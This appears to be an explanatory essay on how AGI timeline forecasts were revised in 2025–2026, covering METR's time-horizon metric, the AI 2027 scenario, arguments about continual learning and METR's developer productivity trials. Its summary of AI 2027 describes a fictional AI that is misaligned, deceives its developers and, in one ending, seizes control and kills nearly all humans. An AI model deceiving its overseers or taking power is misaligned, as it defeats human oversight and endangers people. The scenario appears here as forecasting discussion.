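# How forecasts of early AGI were revised in 2025 and 2026, and what the revisions meant for AI safety strategy

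## What did short AGI timelines mean in early 2025?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI that could do roughly all the intellectual work people can. In early 2025, many people who build AI systems or work on AI safety expected it within two to five years, and some had begun to choose research projects and policy proposals on that basis. Over the rest of that year, several findings led forecasters to name later dates, and in 2026 many of them returned partly or fully to their earlier ones. How much these revisions should have mattered depends on what people had originally claimed, and those claims were more varied and mostly less confident than the slogans of the time suggest.

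In AI forecasting, a "timeline" is a forecast of when AGI, or some other stated milestone, will arrive. The choice of milestone can matter more than anything else in the forecast. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group founded by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, gives an example in *AI Futures Model* (2025). A 2023 survey of AI academics produced a median date for AGI of 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another.

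A careful timeline is a probability distribution over years, and there are two common ways to boil it down to one date. The median is the date by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance. The mode is the single most likely year. These can lie years apart, as two invented forecasters show:

| Year AGI arrives | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5% | 2% |
| 2026 | 12% | 8% |
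| 2027 | 20% | 14% |
| 2028 | 15% | 11% |
| 2029 | 10% | 9% |
| 2030 | 8% | 8% |
| 2031–2035 | 15% | 20% |
| After 2035, or never | 15% | 28% |

In both forecasts, 2027 is the most likely single year for AGI (the mode), but the cumulative probability doesn't pass 50% until 2028 in A and 2030 in B. The probability of AGI by the end of 2027 is 37% in A and 24% in B.

The most likely year (the mode) comes before the median year because AGI cannot arrive earlier than today but could take decades, which gives the distribution a long right tail. A common curve with this shape is the lognormal, whose median is e^μ years away and whose mode is e^(μ−σ²) years away, where σ measures the spread. So if a forecaster becomes less certain but keeps the same median, the most likely year moves earlier. With a median four years away and a σ of 0.8, the mode is about two years away.

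### Reasoning models and what company leaders said

In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, Wiblin (2026) traces the excitement of early 2025 to OpenAI's o1 and o3, the first "reasoning models". Earlier chatbots began answering more or less at once, whereas a reasoning model first writes out a long chain of intermediate steps, in which it can try an approach, find an error and start again. This led to large gains on questions with clear-cut answers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that people with doctorates in the field can mostly answer and others cannot, GPT-4 did little better than guessing in 2023, while o1 scored about 70%, roughly level with the experts.

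Developers obtain this behaviour through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They give the model a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a mathematics problem or code that must pass tests, and let it make many attempts. When an attempt ends in a correct answer, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make similar chains of reasoning more likely. Because no human has to grade the work, the method is easy to run at scale on mathematics, but it is hard to apply to tasks that a program can't check, such as organising a conference. Wiblin recalls that people in the industry hoped skills learned on checkable problems would carry over to messier ones. This was a reasonable hope, since training models to follow instructions had carried over surprisingly well to tasks outside the training set.

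The other ingredient was inference scaling, which means letting a model use more computation each time it answers. The model can write a longer chain of reasoning, or attempt the problem a hundred times and return the most frequent answer. A developer pays for training once, but this extra computation adds a cost to every question. In early 2025 there was a lot of room to increase both ingredients because they had started from almost nothing, and the limits that analysts later found did not yet have much effect on forecasts.

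In January 2025 the leaders of three AI companies spoke about AGI with new confidence. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "we are now confident we know how to build AGI". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, whom Wiblin calls normally more circumspect, said it was "probably three to five years away", having spoken of ten years the previous autumn. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he was "more confident than I've ever been that we're close to powerful capabilities", which he expected in two to three years and described as a "country of geniuses in a data centre".

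These executives had seen unreleased models, but they also had capital to raise, and they were not all describing the same thing. None of them gave a probability distribution, so it is unclear whether "three to five years" was a median or a hunch. Anthropic as a company did predict what it called powerful AI by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Ryan Greenblatt later had to define the term more precisely before he could assess the prediction, which he then gave about a 6% chance. At the start of 2025, by Wiblin's account, forecasters on the public platform Metaculus expected strong AGI in July 2031, later than the executives did.

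### How METR measures a time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, offered a different kind of evidence, which outsiders could check. In March 2025 it proposed a scale for comparing models from different years. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) measures the length of each task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

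The suite has 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. Sixty-six take a person between one and thirty seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a script. Another 97 run from a minute to thirty hours, and seven research-engineering problems are set at eight hours each. METR timed experienced professionals on most of them, in more than 800 attempts, and used researchers' estimates for 21 tasks. It then ran each model about eight times per task, scored every run as a success or a failure, and fitted a curve:

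p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and zero into one half. The fit estimates h and β for each model. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the horizon. β measures how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

The same curve gives horizons at other success rates. For 80% success, the expression in brackets, times β, must equal about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is h divided by e^(1.39/β). Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. For o3, which METR added after first publication, the 50% horizon was about 110 minutes, and a fivefold gap would put its 80% horizon near 22 minutes. A model with a two-hour 50% horizon therefore can't be relied on to complete two-hour tasks alone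 the way an employee can.

The trend caught people's attention. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3, doubling about every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240), and there were signs of a faster pace since 2024. A working month (167 hours) is about six and a half doublings beyond o3. The horizon would reach that length in late 2028 if each doubling took 207 days, or in mid-2027 at the recent pace of four months. Readers could therefore differ by about a year and a half depending on which trend they used, even if they agreed about what the tasks represent.

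The meaning of METR's trend was also open to dispute. METR's human timings come from competent people who are new to the particular job. When METR had contractors fix issues in its own code, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. Models also did worse on "messier" tasks, those with unclear feedback or information the model must find for itself, although performance on these improved at a similar rate. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) raises a more basic problem, which is that the time a task takes people cannot fully explain how hard it is for AI. Models still fail some spatial puzzles that people find simple, yet finish in moments other work that would take a person extremely long. The same paper nonetheless takes the clean trend line as a sign that METR is measuring something real, which seems fair. The trend was good evidence of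 fast progress on well-specified software tasks, but it was not enough by itself to predict when AGI would arrive.

### *AI 2027*

Forecasting AGI from such a trend requires an account of what happens when AI starts doing AI research. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on April 3, gave one in a month-by-month scenario about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival. The scenario drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It started from the executives' predictions, including Altman's talk of "superintelligence in the true sense of the word", and described what it would look like if they came true.

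In the story, OpenBrain aims its models at AI research from the start. By early 2026 the models make its algorithmic progress 50% faster, so a week's work with AI achieves what would otherwise take a week and a half. After that the milestones come quickly. The speed-ups below are from the AI 2027 summary page.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the story | Speed-up of algorithmic progress |
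|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The coding work of the best human in AI research, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 | 4x |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The same for all intellectual work in AI research | August 2027 | 25x |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research vastly better than the best human's | November 2027 | 250x |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every intellectual task, much better than the best human | December 2027 | 2,000x |

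For each step, AI 2027 estimated how long human researchers alone would need to reach the next milestone, then shortened that time to account for the AI's help. OpenBrain's 200,000 copies of its superhuman coder only quadruple the pace of research, because experiments still need scarce computing power and people still have to decide which ones are worth running. Progress becomes explosive in the later steps, when the AI also takes over those decisions. Forecasters call this stretch, from roughly human-level AI to far beyond it, "takeoff", and AI 2027 said its own could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster.

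Meanwhile Chinese agents steal one of OpenBrain's models, which leaves the company only a few months ahead. By September 2027 OpenBrain is two generations past the stolen model, and its newest system turns out to be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend, and it deceives them about this. An insider leaks the evidence, and a committee of company leaders and officials must decide whether to continue. The scenario then splits into two endings. In the race ending, they continue, the AI gains control of government and industry through ordinary deployment, and in 2030 it kills nearly all humans with a bioweapon. In the slowdown ending, they return to a design whose reasoning people can read, align a superintelligence to the committee's wishes, and are lucky that the committee uses its power mostly well.

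Eli Lifland and his four co-authors first wrote the race ending, the course that seemed most plausible to them. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview of August 2026, that they added the second ending to show what success might look like, and because they worried that a single ending would make them seem surer than they were. They also tried to write a version in which humanity had more than a few months to solve alignment, but could not find one they thought realistic.

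### What its authors believed

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) explains the reasoning behind the March 2027 date. One of its two models extends METR's time-horizon trend. It starts from a 15-minute horizon at 80% reliability, the level of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a central doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years on METR's kind of task, though his range ran from one month to 1,200 years. If those are working years, reaching his central guess would take about 16 doublings, or about six years at a constant pace, which points to 2031.

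But Lifland gave a 45% chance that growth would be faster than exponential, which the model represents by making each doubling take 10% less time than the last. The same 16 doublings then take about three years. The infinite series of doublings (4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 and so on) adds up to only 45 months, so on this assumption the horizon passes *any* length before the end of 2028. Neither figure includes the speedup from AI helping with research. One argument for the assumption is that later doublings may be easier, since a person who can manage a one-month project can probably manage a two-month one. Much of the case for 2027 depended on growth being faster than exponential, though Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledged that they had little data to support this.

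Their other model started from the date when AI would master a set of research-engineering tests and added time for what the tests leave out, such as huge codebases and projects with no ready-made feedback. Lifland's median was 2027 under the first model and 2028 under the second. He allowed for the models being wrong, so his own median for a superhuman coder was 2030, with an 80% range from 2026 to beyond 2050. Jurkovic, who was not an author of the scenario, forecast 2028. Forecasters at the firm FutureSearch, who contributed to the same document, forecast 2033. One of them, Schwarz, praised the other forecasts in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* but still expected the milestone later.

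Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts for AGI were also later than the story's date. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median in April 2025 was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 when the writing began, but it moved later during the project. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the scenario to make it readable, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the team kept the year because it was still Kokotajlo's mode and changing it would have been annoying. He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

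One critic, in *Comments on AI 2027*, called the title a very odd choice for people whose median forecasts were 2028 or later, and predicted that events would seem to refute the warning just before anyone needed it. The reply was that 2027 was roughly the year each forecaster thought most likely. That was true, but the title gave only a single year, without the range of uncertainty around it, and it reached a wide audience. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reports that the US vice-president, JD Vance, appeared to refer to the scenario in an interview in May 2025, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus dismissed it as a "work of fiction". Wiblin, whose organisation made a widely watched video about the scenario, concedes that the hype somewhat exceeded what people actually believed.

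The year 2027 stuck because several things pointed to it: Anthropic's official prediction, the early end of Amodei's range, the steeper reading of METR's trend, and now a vivid story. "2027" came to stand for the view that training on checkable problems would soon produce agents that could code unaided, that those agents would take over AI research, and that superintelligence would follow within about a year. Someone could accept that view and still think, as Lifland did, that the sequence would more likely than not begin after 2029.

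## Does AI need to learn on the job before it is AGI?

In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews many of the field's leading researchers, questioned the 2027 view for a reason that had little to do with how clever the models were. Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, argued that they lack continual learning, which means lasting improvement from experience on the job. His argument runs roughly as follows:

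1. People are valuable at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements as they practise. Raw intelligence matters less.
2. A language model keeps the abilities it had on release. Whatever it picks up during a session is lost when the session ends, and the available substitutes don't make up for this.
3. So a model can do many of the tasks in a job but can't hold the job as an employee does.
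4. Nobody has an obvious way to add continual learning to current models, and even ideas that look simple in hindsight have taken years to get working.
5. So AI that can take over white-collar work in general is probably more than a few years away.

Patel's evidence came mostly from his own business. He had spent perhaps a hundred hours building small tools to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays. These short, text-only tasks ought to suit a language model, but he scored the models five out of ten. When he wrote an essay with one, its suggestions were bad for the first few paragraphs. They improved after he rewrote a paragraph and showed it the result, but this adjustment to his taste was lost by the end of the session. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after one mistake and giving the next pupil written notes, which would not teach anyone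 to play however good the notes became.

He gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could do his small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing receipts and emailing people for invoices, as well as a competent manager could in a week. He gave the same odds that by 2032 an AI could learn on the job as easily as a person in any white-collar work, so that after six months an AI video editor would understand his audience as well as a human editor would.

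These dates are less sceptical than the essay's title. Patel thought superintelligence in 2028 was plausible enough to justify preparing for it. He thought the lack of continual learning would delay AGI, but he expected enormous effects once models had it, because copies of one model could do thousands of different jobs and pool what they learned.

### Why notes and further training fall short

A model's knowledge is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Transformer's January 2026 explainer *Teaching AI to learn* describes why companies freeze the weights before release. When a network trains on new material, the changes tend to overwrite what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Researchers first saw this in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and it still happens in large ones. So when a chatbot seems to remember a user, it is looking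 up notes in a separate database.

Within a session, a model does seem to learn from its context window, the text it can take in at once. Patel offered a possible explanation in *AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview with Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla. One version of Meta's Llama 3 has 70 billion weights of 16 bits each. Spread over the 15 trillion tokens (word fragments) of its training text, that is about 0.07 bits per token. The working record the model keeps of a session grows by 320 kilobytes per token, about 35 million times as much. Karpathy likened the weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago, and the context window to working memory.

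Nobody can simply leave the session running, because it would need too much memory. At 320 kilobytes per token, a million tokens would fill 320 gigabytes for a single user. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that a million tokens could amount to days of human learning, and six months in a job would need far more. Patel replied that context windows had hardly grown in two years. This understates the progress, since several companies now offer one to two million tokens, compared with 128,000 for GPT-4 Turbo in 2023. But users report that models get worse at using what is in the window as it fills up, and a larger window does not fix this by itself. Amodei regards this as an engineering problem that companies can solve by training on longer texts and managing memory better.

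Stored notes are a cheaper way for an AI to retain what it learns. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, condenses a long session into a summary and continues from it. Patel found that after doing this, Claude Code would often undo a hard-won optimisation because the summary had left out the reason for it. He expected the problem to be worse in work that relies on tacit skill, which people can't easily put into words.

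The remaining option is to train the model further. A developer can add a small set of new weights to a frozen model, but Transformer reports that this technique, called low-rank adaptation, handles small updates much better than large changes of skill. Patel objected to the labour involved. His editors had improved by noticing what worked with the audience, without anyone building them a separate practice course for every part of their job.

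Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in a comment on Patel's essay, thought this difference was one of degree. People also learn at work by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. Models are worse at judging their own output and need more examples, but they are improving in both respects. He guessed that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would solve Patel's podcasting problems, and that no company had yet made this easy to use. If he is right, continual learning may improve gradually along with other capabilities, without a separate discovery. Greenblatt's median date for "things going crazy" was still about 2032, close to Patel's, even though they disagreed about the obstacle.

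### What the companies' spending suggested

Six months later, in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel made another argument, based on what AI companies were buying. He described a supply chain of firms that build training environments, in which a model practises a skill such as using a web browser or making a financial model in Excel. He could not see how someone could expect AGI soon and also be optimistic about this kind of training. He argued that there is little point in teaching models these skills in advance if they will soon learn them on the job, and that AGI is not close if they won't.

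He illustrated the point with a dinner conversation. A biologist said that her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and they could easily train a model for it. Patel thought the answer missed what makes people worth hiring. Each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and a biologist makes a hundred such judgements a day, so a separate training process for each would not be worthwhile.

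The macrophage example is persuasive, but the companies' spending is weaker evidence than Patel thought. A company that expects continual learning in three years can still earn money until then from a model that knows Excel. Even a fast learner is more useful on the first day if it already knows the common tools, as Patel partly conceded. The purchases suggest that companies expected to need training on such tools for the next year or so, which is consistent with AGI before 2030.

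Karpathy based his forecast in the October interview on a wider set of shortcomings. He thought "decade of agents" was more accurate than "year of agents", a label people were using for 2025. He said an agent should be something like an employee or an intern, but nobody could use existing agents that way because they weren't intelligent enough, handled images and other media poorly, couldn't operate a computer well and didn't remember what people told them. When Patel asked why this would take ten years and not one or fifty, Karpathy said the problems looked solvable but difficult and "it just feels like a decade to me", an intuition he drew from about 15 years of watching predictions succeed and fail.

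He had a historical reason for caution. Researchers had tried to build complete agents too early, first with Atari games and then in his own project at OpenAI, where agents learned to use web pages by trial and error. These efforts made little progress because the agents lacked the general knowledge that language models later supplied, and he suspected that something was still missing. His recent coding experience supported this suspicion. In remarks that Willison (2025) quotes, he said that models kept misunderstanding nanochat, an unusually structured project of his, because they had memorized the usual way of writing such code too well.

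Many people took Karpathy's ten-year forecast as pessimistic. He called his timelines five to ten times more pessimistic than many public predictions, but he also wrote, according to Fortune (2025), that ten years "should otherwise be a very bullish timeline for AGI". He gave no probabilities, so the forecast is best read as an experienced engineer's hunch about when agents will work like employees.

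### Can AI be transformative without it?

In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz rejected the idea that models would have limited effects until they could learn on the job. He argued that even if models stayed at roughly their mid-2025 level, people would find ways to build around what they could do. A firm can divide up the work differently instead of waiting for an AI that fits a job designed for a human.

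He also thought that Patel had given up on his tools too soon. If a few paragraphs of Patel's prose were enough to make the model helpful, Patel could save good examples and load them at the start of every session. If Claude Code kept undoing an optimisation, a programmer could add a comment explaining why it was there. Human employees are also expensive to train. Many are unprofitable for years, and an American doctor needs eight years of university and medical school before a subsidised residency. Few firms had put comparable effort into training a model for one role, partly because a better model would soon replace it. If progress stalled, that investment would start to make sense.

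As for the taxes, Mowshowitz pointed out that an AI developer can divide the work into short steps and check most of them separately. The developer can therefore tell whether a model is going wrong without waiting for it to do two hours of work, which Patel had feared would be necessary. Mowshowitz said he would be inclined to bet on earlier dates than Patel's for both milestones.

These are good objections to the claim that little will change without continual learning, but weaker objections to the claim that AGI requires it. Many firms could reorganise around models that never learn, with large effects on the economy, even if no model could step into an arbitrary job and master it. The workarounds also need people to collect the examples, write the comments and design the steps, and Patel's complaint was that this work must be done afresh for every role.

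Whether AGI needs continual learning depends partly on definitions. An AI that can do roughly all intellectual work must be able to get good at an unfamiliar job, since people do that all the time. It could learn the job by changing its weights or by reading an enormous amount of background in its context window. For forecasting, it matters more whether AI needs this ability before it can automate AI research.

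Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, thought AI did not need to learn on the job before it became AGI. Replying to Patel in 2025, he agreed with most of the essay and put the superhuman coder in early 2028, close to Patel's date for AI doing taxes. But he expected such coders to speed up the search for better algorithms, and gave even odds that a method of continual learning that might otherwise have come in 2032 would arrive by the end of 2028. *AI 2027* imagines a clumsy version first, in which the company retrains its model every week, and later every day, partly on records of the model's work.

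Patel found this order of events "super implausible". Researchers have spent most of a century looking for the algorithm behind general intelligence, and he doubted that an automated researcher could find it without a child's basic learning abilities. Greenblatt agreed with Kokotajlo. He expected full automation of AI research before any model matched the best humans at learning from few examples, because companies could make up for slow learning with more data and computing power. This disagreement accounts for almost all of the four-year gap between Patel's forecast of 2032 and Kokotajlo's of 2028.

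### Coding agents as a test

Programmers began to rely on coding agents in December 2025, within weeks of Patel's second essay. Wiblin says in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that this surprised him because, as far as he could tell, there had been "literally no progress" on continual learning or the other supposed obstacles. The best explanation he knows of is that more data and computing power made agents less likely to fail at each step, until handing over a well-specified project was quicker than doing it oneself. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025, although code volume is only a loose measure of useful work.

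Karpathy also sharply changed his view of coding agents. In October he had called the output of coding models "slop". On December 26 he wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer" and could be ten times more powerful if he learned to use the new tools properly (Alberto, 2026, *Andrej Karpathy Joins Anthropic*). By March 2026 he had not written a line of code in months (Ma, 2026, *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn’t written a line of code in months*). In May he joined Anthropic to build a team that uses its Claude models to speed up research on pretraining, the large training runs that give a model its core abilities. But he did not give a new date for AGI in any of these statements, and continual learning was only one item on his list of what agents lacked.

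This evidence weakened Patel's argument less than it may seem. In June 2025 he had already said that written summaries would prove brittle outside software engineering, which he called unusually "text-based". In the February 2026 interview, Amodei told Patel that customers seldom complained about Claude Code's unfamiliarity with their code. Patel answered that a codebase acts as an external memory, which few other jobs have. Amodei took this as support for his own side, because the model had simply read a codebase that a new engineer might need six months to understand.

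Coding agents show that a model can do long stretches of skilled work without changing its weights, at least where people have written down most of what the worker needs to know. They are much weaker evidence about jobs in which the important knowledge is in people's heads. Amodei thought an AI video editor could also manage without such changes, by studying Patel's past episodes, the history of edits and the audience's reactions, and by asking the staff questions. Patel now scored models at seven out of ten for picking clips, up from the five he had given them for such tasks in 2025, but he still hired people.

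But coding is an exception to the argument, which weakens it as a reason to put AGI in the 2030s. Kokotajlo's forecast depends on AI learning to code first and learning other jobs later, and the events of 2026 fit the start of that sequence. The next step is less certain, because the judgement used to choose experiments is less well recorded in writing than code is.

In his December essay, Patel predicted that by 2030 companies would have made significant progress on continual learning, and models would be starting to earn hundreds of billions of dollars, though without automating all knowledge work. In July 2026 Wiblin judged OpenAI and Anthropic to be on course for a combined annual revenue rate of more than $200 billion by the end of the year. If that happens, the revenue will have arrived about three years early and will not have required the progress on continual learning. Patel seems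 to have been wrong about how much models could earn without this ability, even if he is right that they can't yet take over most jobs.

### Continual learning research in 2026

Some people at AI companies expected continual learning to be solved soon. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, predicted that it "gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026, as Transformer reports. Amodei was more guarded in February, telling Patel that there was "a good chance" of solving it within a year or two. He added that existing training and longer context windows might be enough to produce his "country of geniuses" without it.

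The published research was much further from a product. Google's Titans design attaches a small memory network to a frozen main model and updates only that network when something unexpected happens. Its later Nested Learning approach gives a model several layers that change at different speeds, so that fast ones can absorb new information while slow ones preserve what the model learned earlier. Transformer notes that HOPE, a model built this way, beat standard designs on several benchmarks. But HOPE had at most 1.3 billion weights, compared with an estimated trillion in Google's leading model, and the tests did not measure whether it could learn new skills in a real setting. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, said the method was probably "just making the model forget a little bit less". A system that learned as people do would also have to gather its own training data from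 new experiences and identify the problem it was facing.

Some academics are also optimistic. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a podcast from the venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". But he is a founder talking about his own method, and curing forgetting would still leave the other problems that Liu describes.

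Patel's forecast about taxes depends on a different skill, operating ordinary software. In 2025 Douglas and his colleague Trenton Bricken expected agents to do this reliably by the end of 2026. Amodei reported in February that scores on OSWorld, a test of computer use, had risen from about 15% to 65–70% in about 15 months. Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, still considers progress slow compared with coding, and suggests that fast progress requires tasks that are easy to repeat as well as easy to check. A developer can set a thousand agents to work on identical copies of a program, but Amazon will detect and block a thousand agents sent through its checkout, and building replicas of such sites takes a lot of labour.

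In August 2026 Patel still held his main claim. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he repeats the saxophone comparison and says that an AI that carries only written notes from one session to the next cannot do whole jobs as well as people. He treats continual learning throughout as still to come. In December he had said that companies might release an early version in 2026 and need another five to ten years to reach the human level, which suggests a date between 2031 and 2036.

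He did change his view of the consequences. In December he doubted that the first company to make progress would pull far ahead, since rivals had always caught up. He now expects a leader's advantage to grow, because the best model would attract the most work and learn the most from it. Customers would also be reluctant to switch, because they would lose a model with months of experience of their business.

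Daily updates would also complicate safety testing, because a company or regulator that tests a model before release assumes that users will get the same model. Patel infers that governments should not base safety rules on a single test before release, and suggests that monthly or quarterly inspections would suit such systems better. He also knows of little research on how to keep a model's values stable while its weights change.

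## What did the trial of AI coding tools find?

In July 2025, a month after Patel's essay, METR published *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a randomized trial of whether AI tools made skilled programmers faster. Sixteen developers completed 246 real tasks, with AI allowed on about half of them. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

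Outside experts were even further off. METR described the study in detail to 34 economics experts and 54 machine-learning experts and offered to pay them for accurate predictions. On average, the economics experts predicted a time saving of 39%, and the machine-learning experts predicted 38%.

### How METR ran the trial

The developers worked on large open-source projects. One was jsdom, which participant Domenic Denicola describes as an attempt to write most of a web browser engine in JavaScript. On average, the projects were about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for five years. Nearly all the developers had used chatbots before, but only 44% had used Cursor, the AI code editor that METR gave them.

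Each developer listed bug fixes and new features that the project needed, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed for each task. If it was, the developer could use any tool or none, and most chose Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The finished work went through the project's normal review as a pull request, a proposed change that other developers inspect before merging. The developers reported their total time, including time spent on changes the reviewers asked for, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

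Several earlier studies had counted output, such as lines of code or pull requests, which AI can increase even when developers get no more done. METR avoided this problem by defining each task before the coin flip. In *METR's AI productivity study is really good*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke also praised the trial for testing then-current models, since many studies still relied on much older ones.

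By chance, the AI-allowed tasks were slightly harder. Developers had expected them to take 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the others. METR corrected for this with a regression:

log T = α + β · AI + δ · log F + ε

T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is random variation. β therefore measures the effect of AI access among tasks that looked equally hard in advance, and e^β − 1 is the percentage change in time. The 19% slowdown corresponds to a β of about 0.17. Simply comparing average times would have given a 34% slowdown.

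The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. The trial is therefore strong evidence against the 24% time saving the developers expected, but it gives only a rough estimate of the slowdown. METR (2025) considered presenting only the gap between expectation and result, without stressing the slowdown. Although the claim that AI makes programmers slower was easier to repeat, the evidence for the gap was stronger.

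### Why were the developers slower?

Developers didn't have to use AI, so any who noticed that it was wasting time could have stopped. Becker and colleagues think overconfidence is one reason the developers kept using it. The researchers examined 20 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, although the sample was too small to separate their effects reliably.

Two of the other causes of the slowdown were how well the developers knew their projects and how large the projects were. AI slowed people down more on tasks they already knew how to do. One developer said that no agent could outperform the person who maintained a specialised part of the code. Another, who was working with Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves or shares changes) for the first time, thought AI had saved three hours.

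The developers also relied on knowledge that nobody had written down. One explained that a particular line had to stay for compatibility with old data, and that a model would not have this information. Patel made a similar complaint about AI at work.

The fifth cause was unreliable output. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to the code they kept. In the screen recordings METR analysed, developers spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up AI output and another 4% waiting for it.

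Developers who had used Cursor before were slowed down about as much as the many who were new to it, and METR saw no clear improvement over the first 50 hours of use. The one developer with more than 50 hours was faster with AI, so long practice may help, but one person is too few to show it.

Other objections have less support. Developers who used similar editors with and without AI were still 24% slower with AI. METR found forbidden AI use in only 3 of 54 recordings, and it found almost the same slowdown when it timed tasks from recordings instead of the developers' reports. It is less clear whether some developers traded speed for comfort. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor, and some said working with AI took less effort.

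Becker and colleagues said their result was consistent with large gains from AI on small new projects or unfamiliar code. They did not claim that AI failed to help most programmers or people in other fields. They also said that better models, or better ways of using existing ones, could speed up the same developers on the same projects.

### How could time horizons grow at the same time?

The slowdown is compatible with METR's fast-growing time horizons because a time horizon reflects what a model can do alone on a test, while the trial measured how long a person with AI needed to produce work that a demanding project would accept.

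The human comparison also differs, because METR times its test tasks with newcomers. METR had found that newcomers take 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, so a task that takes a newcomer an hour might take a maintainer 3 to 12 minutes, which leaves AI little time to save.

Automatic scoring widens the gap. METR's *Research Update* (2025) examined AI agents' attempts at 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agents often wrote code that worked but was unusable as it stood because it lacked adequate tests, broke formatting rules or was poorly written. In a talk for AI Engineer, Becker added that test environments are often self-contained and require little coordination between people.

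AI models could improve on tests without saving developers time at first. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand, and prompting an AI and checking its attempt takes 20 minutes. If one attempt in five is usable, and the developer otherwise does the task by hand, the average time is 68 minutes. It falls to 50 minutes if half the attempts are usable, and to 32 minutes if four in five are. Better models could therefore turn a slowdown into a large time saving quite quickly.

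### What did the slowdown imply for AGI forecasts?

Fast scenarios depend on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a piece of work. *AI 2027* needed an uplift of 1.5 in algorithmic progress by early 2026. In METR's trial, which ran mostly in February and March 2025, the uplift was about 0.84, meaning that AI slowed the work down. If AI had slowed AI research by the same amount, companies would have had about a year to raise the uplift from 0.84 to 1.5.

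But the trial did not test the short programs that AI researchers often write from scratch for a single experiment, so it was much better evidence about mature software than about how much AI sped up work inside an AI company. The developers also misjudged the tools' effect on their own work by about 40 percentage points, so even an AI researcher's feeling that AI had doubled their output was weak support for a forecast.

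Even a real gain in coding speed produces a smaller gain in research speed. If a researcher spends half the week coding and AI makes the coding twice as fast, the same work takes three-quarters of the time, an uplift of 1.33. If coding became instantaneous, the uplift would be only 2, because the other half of the work would take just as long. The larger uplifts in *AI 2027* therefore require AI to take over much of the other work too.

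### Why did METR's second trial fail?

METR began another trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code. It collected data on 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less time with AI, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

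Both intervals include zero, and METR trusts neither estimate. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty hours by hand. METR had also cut pay to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

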